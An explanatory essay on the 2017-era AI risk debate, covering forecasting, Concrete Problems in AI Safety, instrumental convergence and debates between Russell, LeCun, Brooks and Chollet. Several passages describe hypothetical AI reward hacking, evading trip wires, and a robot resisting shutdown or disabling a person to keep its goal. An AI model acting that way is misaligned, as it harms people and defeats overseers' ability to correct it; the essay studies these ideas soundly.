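Waiting would be much safer if people could tell when to stop waiting. In October 2017, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they could not. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, while those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to people's fear of looking panicky. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but it lets everyone leave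 without embarrassment.

In his view, AGI will have no such alarm. Every sign will be open to dispute, and experts will keep saying AGI is decades away until shortly before it arrives. He claimed that AGI would look about equally distant to most researchers whether it was fifty years away or two, but he did not predict that it was close.

The evidence came from cases in which experts had wrongly dismissed a technology or thought it was far off. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Dafoe and Russell had given the similar example of Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". By their account, Leo Szilard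 thought of the nuclear chain reaction within 24 hours.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agreed with much of Yudkowsky's conclusion but found the stories less clear-cut than they sound. The only evidence of Wright's forecast is a speech he gave in 1908, so it may have been a moment of frustration that was exaggerated in retelling. Fermi had called the chain reaction a "remote possibility", but when someone asked what that meant, he said ten percent. Events with that probability do sometimes happen, so he may not have been wrong. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard and led him to look for a way to do what Rutherford had called impossible, which makes the timing less of a coincidence.

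Some readers thought that Aird had helped the other side. One pointed out that if experts say "remote" when they mean ten percent, the word is no reason to relax. If Ng had privately thought the risk was ten percent, comparing it to overpopulation on Mars would have been badly misleading.

The more serious problem is how the cases were chosen. Anyone who looks for experts who were too pessimistic will find some, even if experts are usually right. AI itself has plenty of examples of the opposite mistake, starting with the people at Dartmouth who expected human-level machines within a generation. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter*, calls overconfident predictions about AI "as old as the field itself", though he still takes the risks seriously.

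The cases are a biased sample of expert forecasts, so they are very weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. But they are reasonable evidence against the narrower belief that the leading people in a field would surely know if a breakthrough were close. A few good counterexamples are enough to refute that belief, and Fermi is one. He knew as much about the subject as almost anyone alive, and he still thought that what he was about to build was probably impossible.

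A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. Before every roll, including the one that lands on 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls. On this view, Wright and Fermi may have reasoned well, and better reasoning would not have warned them. But the comparison works only if progress depends on unpredictable discoveries, rather than building up gradually in a way people can observe.

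Yudkowsky tried to find out how well researchers could predict near-term progress. At a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a trophy does not fit into a bag because "it" is too large, is "it" the trophy or the bag? Programs were then scoring between 50 and 60 percent, and within months one had reached about 70.

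This is one man's account of his opponents, and their silence is weaker evidence than he thought. Someone who doesn't know which rockets will fly in the next two years can still be sure that nobody will walk on Pluto in the next fifty. Still, the panelists' hesitation suggests that they had no detailed picture of what would come next, and that their confidence about AGI was based on something vaguer.

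In 2020 Etzioni proposed his own warning signs, which he called canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces his article in full, along with a critic's objections. The canaries were programs that could formulate their own learning problems, cars that could drive as well as people, AI doctors, and machines that could hold a substantial conversation on a rich topic. Chatbots have since learned to hold such conversations. Etzioni wrote that once a canary died, meaning that AI had reached one of these milestones, there would be "ample time" to design reliable off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

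The critic accepted most of the canaries but did not accept that they would leave ample time to prepare. If a canary's death means that human-level AI is close, it comes too late for preparation that takes decades. The two sides disagreed more about how much work was needed than about the signs. Etzioni imagined designing an off-switch, while the critic thought that off-switches would not be enough and that the necessary work might take many years. In the worked example, Etzioni would reject the figure of 20 years.

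He also objected to planning for enormous but extremely unlikely disasters, because such reasoning can justify almost anything. That is a fair objection when the probabilities are tiny. The critic answered that AGI was more likely to arrive soon than a house was to burn down, and people buy fire insurance.

Some researchers take positions between waiting for one clear sign and giving up on signs. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a method for identifying early warning signs so that governments and the public could prepare. Grace (2021), who also led the survey of 2,778 AI authors, doubted that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky supposed. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. She thought that people usually start taking a danger seriously because evidence builds up, discussion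 spreads, and a few of them are willing to look foolish early. If so, people can do more as the evidence gets stronger, without having to act before they are convinced or wait for a signal that never comes. Grace admitted, however, that this process might be too slow for AI.

### Can anyone work on a machine that does not exist?

Ng suspected that early work is useless, and if he was right, none of this matters. An engineer in 1850 who worried about air traffic control could not have done much about it, and similarly, nobody in 2016 knew what an AGI would look like.

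The most influential answer came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that talk of superintelligence had made discussion of AI accidents needlessly speculative. They instead described five problems that engineers could already experiment on and that would probably matter more as AI improved, illustrating them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

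- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns rewards when it sees no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and nobody has time to check every decision.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with its mop, but not in an electrical socket.
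- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean in offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

The vase shows why it is difficult for even a competent programmer to fix these problems one at a time. The designer could subtract points for breaking it, but the robot might damage many other things in the room, and nobody can list them all. A more general solution is to penalise the robot for any change in the room from how it was at the start. But that gives the robot an incentive to stop other people from changing anything. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

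None of this depends on how the robot works inside. The designer wants one thing but can write down or measure only something close to it, and a system that pursues the written version hard enough will satisfy it in ways the designer didn't want. In a real example from Amodei and colleagues, an evolutionary program had to design a circuit that kept time, and it produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. They expected such problems to grow as machines acted more independently and in more complicated surroundings, because there would be more ways to go wrong and fewer chances for a person to step in.

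This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could do anything useful yet. Five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark and described some progress on side effects, including simple simulated worlds for testing whether a program avoids irreversible damage. One method, which treats the designer's stated goal as incomplete, avoids side effects to some degree.

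"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a weaker reply to the worry that early solutions will not last. It includes a suggestion to leave a deliberate flaw in a system as a trip wire, which would alert people if the machine tried to exploit the flaw. But Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable machine might recognise the trip wire, avoid it, and do something harmful but less obvious. A method that works on every machine available for testing could therefore fail on the machines that people most need it for.

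The paper also gave the sceptics an argument. If the same faults appear in ordinary products, companies have commercial reasons to fix them and will do much of the work without believing in superintelligence. Ng could support every experiment in the paper and still think it too early to worry about superintelligence. Researchers still disagree about whether some problems appear only in machines capable enough to hide them. Companies would not encounter those problems early enough to practise fixing them.

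## Would such machines be possible, and would they be dangerous?

The date would hardly matter if machines more capable than people could never exist, or would be harmless if they did. Films usually show the danger as a machine that becomes conscious, turns evil and attacks. Russell dismissed this as "just silly" in an article for Scientific American's *The Rise of AI* (2016). The argument that worried Russell and Bostrom involves neither consciousness nor hatred. It goes roughly like this:

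1. People can build machines much more capable than themselves.
2. A capable machine pursues the goal its designers gave it, and intelligence alone will not lead it to a better one.
3. Designers can easily specify the wrong goal.
4. For most goals, a machine will achieve more if it stays switched on and acquires resources.
5. The more capable the machine is, the harder it is for people to correct it.
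6. A very capable machine with the wrong goal could therefore do enormous and permanent harm.

### How an ordinary goal could become dangerous

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the idea that intelligence will not correct a bad goal, and called it the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He argued that more or less any level of this skill could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

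People often object that a truly intelligent being would realise that pursuing a strange goal was pointless or wrong. Bostrom replied that even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would act on, a machine might be unable to grasp them and still be superb at planning. This seems right, but it only shows that strange goals are possible, not that a machine trained to do something useful would be likely to end up with one.

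Russell expects mistakes because a goal almost always leaves something out. He explained in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises a quantity that depends on only some features of the world, it will often push the other features to extremes. For example, a car whose only goal is to minimise journey time will take every bend as fast as it can, because nothing in the goal counts against making the passengers sick. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that this is likely when a machine has to maximise something, but less obvious when it only has to bring a quantity to some ordinary level. Even so, this step of the argument had the best evidence in 2017, since engineers had already seen small cases of it, like the evolved circuit that ended up working as a radio.

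The step from having a goal to seeking resources is harder to establish. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell repeats an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. A machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would do best by converting the whole planet into a computer. Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. A machine can do more for its goal while it is running, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then stop working towards the original one.

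The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this idea with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between uncertain outcomes. Gallow assumed that a superintelligence's desires were drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices it would be more likely to make. Gallow found a bias towards keeping its desires as they were, leaving less to chance, and keeping more choices open for later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

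The gap arises because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not going to try to make it, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to accumulate resources, because that would delay the delivery.

But engineers do not choose goals at random, and some of the goals they choose are open-ended. Almost any extra resource would help a machine calculate more digits of pi or make as much money as possible. Whether the step holds therefore depends on which goals advanced machines would have, which nobody knew in 2017.

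Some researchers said that people could switch a dangerous machine off. Russell answered that a superintelligent machine would have anticipated that. Confining it to a sealed computer where it could only answer questions also seemed unlikely to work, since nobody had yet invented a firewall secure against ordinary humans. Russell often asked whether gorillas would be glad that their ancestors had produced humans, but he admitted that the analogy was inexact because gorillas did not design us. Designers have a large advantage over the gorillas because they can choose a machine's goals and test it while it is still weak.

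Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in 2014, found the argument convincing but wrote in the World Economic Forum article that such points alone did not establish a serious existential threat. He added that the technical problems might look easier after a few more decades of research, or governments might cooperate as they had to protect the ozone layer.

Russell also thought the problem could be solved. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, the idea that interested the guests at Asilomar. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot thinks its plan has a 70 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm. If it acts immediately, the expected benefit is 7 minus 6, or 1 unit. If it waits for its owner, who knows which is true and will switch it off if the plan is harmful, the expected benefit is 7 units, so the robot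 does better by leaving the switch alone.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can vanish if the owner makes mistakes. Russell acknowledged that people are "irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed", so a machine cannot simply infer their values from their behaviour. He expected commercial pressure to help, because a single domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner could put the industry out of business.

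### Brooks on competence and magic

Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory and founded two robot companies, including iRobot. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, published on 7 September 2017, Brooks (2017) complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. A month later, MIT Technology Review brought the essay to a wider audience as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). Brooks argued that nobody had good grounds for predicting what AGI would be like, or for thinking that it would take people by surprise. He did not claim that it was impossible, and said he would like it to exist.

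One of the seven mistakes is confusing performance with competence. If a stranger tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume that the stranger could also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people can eat one. In 2017 a program could caption the photograph but could not answer those questions. Brooks thought people constantly made this mistake about AI. When they saw a machine do one thing well, they assumed it knew everything else that a person who could do it would know. Words such as "learning" and "playing" made the mistake more likely. Deep Blue and AlphaGo had beaten champions at chess and Go, but they could not have coped with a small change to the rules that a human player would handle easily.

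Brooks's argument was correct about the AI of 2017, and it was a good reason not to take a victory at Go as a sign that AGI was close. General models can now answer his questions about Frisbees, so the example is out of date. But Bostrom and Russell were asking what would happen if somebody achieved general competence, not inferring it from a board game. Russell also partly feared the gap that Brooks described, where a machine performs brilliantly without understanding what people care about.

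Brooks's complaint about magic challenges them more directly. He imagined bringing Isaac Newton to present-day Trinity College Chapel and handing him an iPhone. Newton would not know how it worked, so he would not know its limits. He might think it could run for ever without charging, or turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people talked about AGI in the same way. When he questioned what it would be able to do, they told him he did not understand how powerful it would be, a claim that no evidence could refute.

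Yudkowsky used a very similar example that year to argue the opposite. Someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a law relating pressure and temperature that nobody had discovered. A superintelligence might similarly have methods that we could not recognise in advance.

The two examples are compatible. If we cannot foresee what a much more capable machine could do, we cannot be confident either that it would defeat every safeguard or that the safeguards would hold. Brooks was right that "it will be powerful enough" is not an argument. But Russell's argument required only a machine that was better at achieving its goals than people were at stopping it, not one with unlimited powers.

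Brooks also distrusted trends. In the early 2000s, he used to show sponsors how much storage a $400 iPod had. It rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If it had kept doubling every year, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. The growth stopped because people could already carry all the music they owned. Brooks thought deep learning was an isolated success that had taken thirty years, and that no law guaranteed another one.

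His final objection was that films add one astonishing machine to an otherwise unchanged world. He wrote that somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines would appear long before any evil superintelligence, and "really grumpy machines" before those. People would adapt along the way. Factories also replace their equipment very slowly. Tesla, for example, was still advertising for technicians who could program a type of controller introduced in 1968.

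Factories are slow to replace their machines, which is a good reason to doubt that robots would soon take half of all jobs, one of the predictions Brooks was attacking. This is less relevant to a dangerous program, which could do harm before factories replaced anything. The point about grumpy machines would be reassuring if weaker machines had the same faults as stronger ones, and if people had enough time to learn from the weaker ones before the stronger ones arrived.

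### Could intelligence explode?

Nobody at Asilomar had settled how much time there would be. Conn lists a workshop panel there called "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" In November 2017 Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, argued for no takeoff in his essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

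Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He wrote that a human brain is specialised in being human and might not survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this, because the theorem is about random problems and is trivial.

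Yudkowsky explained what is wrong with it using a coin that may be biased. If the coin has landed heads M times and tails N times, a rule named after the mathematician Laplace gives the probability of heads on the next throw as (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. If every possible sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the rule would be useless, because you could learn nothing about the next throw even from a thousand heads in a row. But our world has regularities, so the rule works whichever way the coin is biased. A person is more general still, and can notice patterns the rule ignores, such as heads and tails alternating.

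So some methods are more general than others in the real world. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, had drawn a similar lesson from the theorem in Scientific American in 2016. People can learn to play chess, build bridges and do AI research, though evolution didn't prepare them for any of these, so the human mind must be using some general assumptions about the world, and a machine might be able to use them too.

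Chollet argued more convincingly that minds develop through a body, an upbringing and a culture. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and a language of perhaps 5,000 words. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world today, so Chollet inferred that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are almost the same, so the differences between people are a poor guide to a machine that might think a million times faster. He argued that studying the cleverest chimpanzee would not justify concluding that no human would ever walk on the Moon. He also cited DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which had recently taught itself Go in three days without any human games and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

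AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can surpass people at something without first absorbing their culture. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could do the same in science. The rules of Go are simple and completely known, so the program could play against itself inside a computer and find out who had won at the end of each game, whereas a biologist testing an idea has to wait for cells to grow.

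Chollet's essay centered on feedback. He accepted that systems can improve themselves, and repeated this in an AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*. Science already does, because discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. But he argued that when one part of a system improves, another part holds the system back. For example, as knowledge grows, scientists need longer training and each masters a smaller piece of it. As a result, he argued, science advances at a roughly steady pace however much effort goes into it. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed bureaucracy, which he did not expect to slow a single machine. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially and that a nuclear bomb works by feedback too.

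Whether a feedback loop leads to an explosion depends on how each improvement compares in size with the one before. Suppose an AI raises its ability by 10 points, and each improvement makes possible another half as large. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never add up to more than 20. If each improvement is instead twice as large as the one before, the gains are 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on, and the AI's ability explodes. Chollet expected the gains to stay level or shrink, while Yudkowsky thought they could grow. The world economy is not much help as a comparison, because at 3 percent growth a year it takes more than twenty years to double.

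Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their computers. This implies that only about 2 percent of their work cannot be sped up. If the true share were 20 percent, progress would be only five times faster. That would still fit a decade of research into two years, but few people would call it an explosion. Neither man had measured this share, and in 2017 nobody could have measured how well an AI would do AI research.

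Russell's argument does not require an intelligence explosion. A machine that took thirty years to overtake people could still have the wrong goal. But if Chollet was right about the pace, people would have many chances to notice the problem, and it would be easier to correct the machine in time.

### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

LeCun argued that a machine would not try to survive or dominate, and his case did not depend on superintelligence being impossible. He had told the BBC that there would be no Terminator, because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They wrote that people associate intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were violent primates and intelligence helped them to rise.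 But among other clever animals, orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. LeCun and Zador argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, unlike machines.

This is a good answer to the films, but Bostrom had already accepted most of it. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence "does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it", which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom and Russell claimed that a machine would have a reason to survive whatever its goal was, even without an instinct for survival. Russell had argued in *Vanity Fair* that a robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

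When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, Russell, Bengio and others replied in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell described a tiny imaginary world in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person will interfere.

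Zador answered that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. LeCun answered that only a very stupid designer would leave out a safeguard. The table below shows the robot's expected score in each case, if it earns 1 point for delivering the coffee and there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch it off.

| What else is true (all numbers invented) | Robot leaves the person alone | Robot disables the person |
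|---|---|---|
| Nothing but coffee counts | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Retaliation would stop the robot 5% of the time | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| The designer subtracts 0.5 for disabling a person | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Russell is right about the top row, since an innocent goal can create a motive for harming people without any hatred or instinct. Zador and LeCun are right about the other rows, where either change makes leaving the person alone the better choice.

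But both protections have limits. If the robot became capable enough to cut the risk of retaliation to 0.5 percent, disabling the person would score 0.995 and again be the better plan. LeCun's penalty does not weaken as the robot becomes more capable, but like a penalty for breaking the office robot's vase, it covers only what the designer thought of. The robot could avoid the penalty and score 1.00 by locking the kitchen door so that nobody could reach the switch.

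LeCun did not think designers would have to get everything right the first time. People correct children by teaching them and companies by passing laws, and he expected machines to be easier to correct, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He gave the example of his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since the company had noticed the problem and fixed it.

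The Facebook example supports both of them. Competent people chose a bad objective for a system that affected billions of users, and they were able to replace that objective because the software could not resist. Bostrom had argued that a capable machine with a fixed goal would have a reason to prevent such changes, and this is one of the few parts of his theory that Gallow's calculations support. LeCun's remedy therefore works if machines accept correction, but the dispute was about whether they would.

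He made three other arguments. The first was that the robot would have no further reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, which is true of a task that ends but not of a goal like making as much money as possible. The second was that a superintelligent machine would still be physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. The third was that people could build a second machine solely to stop the dangerous one, and it would win because specialised machines always beat general ones. That was a fair description of chess programs, but a machine that had to guard against anything a superintelligence might try would need to be very general itself, and its designers could get its goal wrong too.

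LeCun also pointed out that essentially no AI system in use was autonomous. Engineers trained each system in advance, and it then did its job without further reference to the objective. This was largely true in 2019, though many systems now work as agents. He thought the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous and intelligent machine. Russell replied that you do not need to know how a future machine will achieve its objective to see that pursuing the wrong objective more effectively would be worse.

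By the end they had narrowed the disagreement. LeCun suggested they all agreed that people must be able to update a machine's objective, because nobody can predict all its consequences. He doubted only that anyone would accidentally build a machine both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio suspected that a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. If failure meant killing everyone alive, the remaining 0.1 percent would amount to about eight million expected deaths.

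In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, said the exchange might leave a newcomer more confused than before. He thought the participants should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a machine would learn to seek it. Russell had shown that power-seeking can happen in a world he designed for the purpose, and Zador thought it was as unnatural as solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. Neither the toy example nor the comparison with arithmetic can show how common such solutions would be in the real world.

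### Where other leading researchers stood

Russell sometimes spoke as if nearly all his colleagues were in denial. In *Defining Intelligence*, he complained that a report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI had basically denied that human-level AI was possible. If that was the field's official position, he said, "they should all just resign". But several of the best-known researchers held views between his and LeCun's.

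Bengio was one of them. In the 2019 exchange he agreed with LeCun that the Terminator was misleading and that engineers have much more control over machines than over people. But he found it hard to rule out a machine that could foil attempts to give it safe objectives, and he thought it was not too early to start working on the problem. He had a separate worry that even if researchers learned to make AI safe, one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system.

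Hassabis was also somewhere in the middle, and found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research on neural networks goes back to the 1980s, wrote on Reddit in 2015 that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". He hoped that people could set a machine on the right path at the start if it rewrote its own code only when it could prove that the change served its original goal. But he expected other people to build such machines with different goals, and the machines to compete.

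Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, was more pessimistic about people than about machines. According to a 2015 article in *The New Yorker*, he told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether anyone could control such an AI, Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He admitted that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

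## How many camps were there, and what did they have in common?

Baum's paper on reconciling the two sides of the AI debate appeared online in June 2017, a month before Musk and Zuckerberg quarrelled in public. Baum divided AI experts into futurists, who wanted attention to go to AI that might radically transform the world in the long term, and presentists, who wanted it to go to AI that already existed or soon would. Both positions are about priorities, so a presentist could still expect superintelligence to arrive eventually. Baum noted that some experts held both views.

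### Two ways to become a futurist

Some futurists wanted to build a machine that could think about anything. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, called this "the grand dream of artificial intelligence" in his 2008 doctoral thesis. Few researchers pursued it, because it promised little practical use for years. Ben Goertzel, who did, argued that building a general intelligence is a fundamentally different task from building a narrow one. The general models of 2026 grew out of methods for narrow jobs such as translation, so getting from narrow systems to general ones seems to have been easier than Goertzel thought.

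Others started from the belief that future lives matter as much as present ones. They looked for anything that could permanently change the course of civilisation, so they weighed superintelligence against nuclear war and global warming, and hardly at all against biased software. Baum thought this explained why the futurists attracted so many philosophers and cosmologists.

Baum acknowledged that this outlook can seem harsh. A futurist might reply to Crawford's complaint about racial bias in court software that the bias will make little difference to humanity in the long run. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality, which leads people to oppose racial bias, could also lead them to set it aside. But the futurist's reply assumes that present injustices have few lasting effects, which is far from obvious.

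Most AI researchers were presentists, usually for less idealistic reasons. They liked to work on real systems they could test, and they couldn't test ideas about machines far in the future. Many also thought the effects of their work on society were someone else's responsibility. Baum pointed out that America's National Science Foundation judges proposals on both "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts", and that scientists often treat the second as less important.

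This led him to propose a different division. Intellectualists think people should develop AI for its own sake, as an intellectual achievement, while societalists think they should develop it for its effects on society. The table below classifies four researchers under both divisions, based on what they had said or written.

| Researcher | Which AI deserves attention? | What is AI research for? |
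|---|---|---|
| Kate Crawford | Existing AI | Its effects on society |
| Andrew Ng | Existing AI | Mostly its effects on society |
| Stuart Russell | Future AI | Its effects on society |
| Shane Legg (in 2008) | Future AI | Largely the intellectual achievement |

The differences in the middle column explain who argued with whom in 2017. Crawford and Ng both thought that fear of superintelligence distracted people from more urgent problems, while Russell thought the fear was justified. But the column doesn't show what Crawford and Russell had in common. Russell wanted the field to stop "building pure intelligence for its own sake" and to treat concern for the consequences as part of being an AI researcher. Crawford wanted much the same from the engineers building software at the time.

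The last column shows this similarity and a difference between Russell and Legg. Both took superintelligence seriously, but Legg's grand dream is a reason to build it, while Russell's worry is a reason to wait until people know how to make it safe. The labels describe motives better than they describe people, though, because Legg also thought such machines could be dangerous.

Nobody in the table wanted to develop existing AI for its own sake, though Baum's description of the profession suggests that many researchers did. Researchers who don't consider AI's effects on society their responsibility rarely write opinion articles about them. The public debate was therefore mostly between societalists, and may have made the profession look more concerned about consequences than it was. Baum had no figures for the size of any group, and relied on reading and on conversations with both factions.

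He wanted societalists to stop fighting one another and start persuading everyone else. As an example, he rewrote a passage in which Crawford had called hand-wringing about superintelligence a distraction from discrimination. He instead called "intellectual triumphalism" the distraction, and listed a possible threat to humanity as a problem alongside discrimination.

Baum suggested starting with existing AI, because more researchers and politicians cared about it. He thought researchers who got used to considering its consequences would probably keep doing so as AI became more powerful, and that some would come to care about future generations. This is sensible, but a presentist could fairly see it as a plan to turn researchers into futurists. It also doesn't address Crawford's original complaint that warnings about superintelligence were attracting millions of dollars, because two groups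 that agree to care about society can still want the same money.

### Sorting people by what they expect

Tegmark, the physicist who had questioned the panel at Asilomar, published a different classification that August in his book *Life 3.0*. He sorted people by when they expected superhuman AI and whether they thought it would be good. Digital utopians, such as Google's co-founder Larry Page, expected it this century and welcomed it. Techno-sceptics, such as Ng and Brooks, thought it was too distant to worry about. Members of what Tegmark called the beneficial-AI movement, including Russell and himself, thought it could well come this century and would be good only if people worked to make it safe. He used the term Luddites for those who were sure it would be bad.

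This map separates Page from Russell, whom Baum would have grouped together as futurists. That is an improvement, because two people who expect superintelligence in the same year can disagree completely about whether to hurry towards it. But because the map is built around superhuman AI, it has no obvious place for people like Crawford, who think the conversation should be about something else. Her complaint about court software would be just as strong whether superintelligence came in ten years or never, and whether it turned out to be wonderful or terrible. Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also places his own movement in the moderate position, between the utopians and the Luddites.

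Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the terms themselves were causing problems. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several different things, sometimes within a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues as those society was already grappling with, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. By these definitions, a harm from today's AI so gradual that nobody notices it until 2060 would be neither a near-term nor a long-term issue.

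Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four things people had mixed together: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree. The next table applies them to three worries.

| Worry | How advanced is the AI? | How long would the effects last? | How certain are they? | How extreme are they? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
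| Court software treats Black defendants unfairly | Existing | Years, perhaps generations | Fairly certain | Severe for those affected |
| Constant data collection changes what people expect to keep private | Existing | Decades or longer | Uncertain | Moderate, but for whole societies |
| A superintelligence pursues the wrong goal | Far beyond existing AI | Possibly for ever | Very uncertain | Possibly extinction |

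People who have to choose between near-term and long-term issues can easily overlook privacy, because the technology already exists but its full effects are still to come. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected such questions. They classed AI Now's work as being about existing systems and immediate effects, and placed their own in the neglected area, so they had some interest in drawing attention to it. But their point is a good one, and it also weakens the case for futurists ignoring discrimination, because biased software would matter in the long term, by any definition, if it made inequality permanent.

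The four dimensions also help explain why people choose different problems. Preventing the most extreme harms usually means accepting more uncertainty, so people who want solid evidence usually have to work on harms that have already begun. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that this tension was a central cause of the division. Moral beliefs matter too. Someone who thinks we should help the worst-off people first will probably work on fairness, however plausible superintelligence seems.

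The number of camps therefore depends on the question, and no single division separates everyone who disagreed in 2017. Even with only two positions on each of the four dimensions, there would be sixteen possible combinations. Researchers are unlikely to be spread evenly across them, and people have since used surveys to look for the groups that researchers actually form.

### Could they cooperate without agreeing?

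If the camps overlapped so much, perhaps they could work together. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each side would help its own cause by paying attention to the other. People worried about superintelligence should care about present policy, because today's rules and collaborations could shape what happens later. Those working on privacy or bias could use the other side's forecasts and plans for unlikely events.

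Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, went further and proposed a method, the "incompletely theorized agreement," which they borrowed from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they support the same action for different reasons and decide not to argue about the reasons. It is most useful when a problem is urgent and nobody is likely to settle the underlying argument soon. In the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, countries with very different philosophies agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

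Suppose a government proposes restrictions on AI that secretly manipulates citizens. A presentist might support them because companies already use people's data to influence what they buy. A futurist might support them because a future regime could use such methods to stay in power forever. They can both support the law without agreeing on the reason. Stix and Maas expected similar overlaps on disinformation, military AI, and how openly researchers should publish work that others could misuse.

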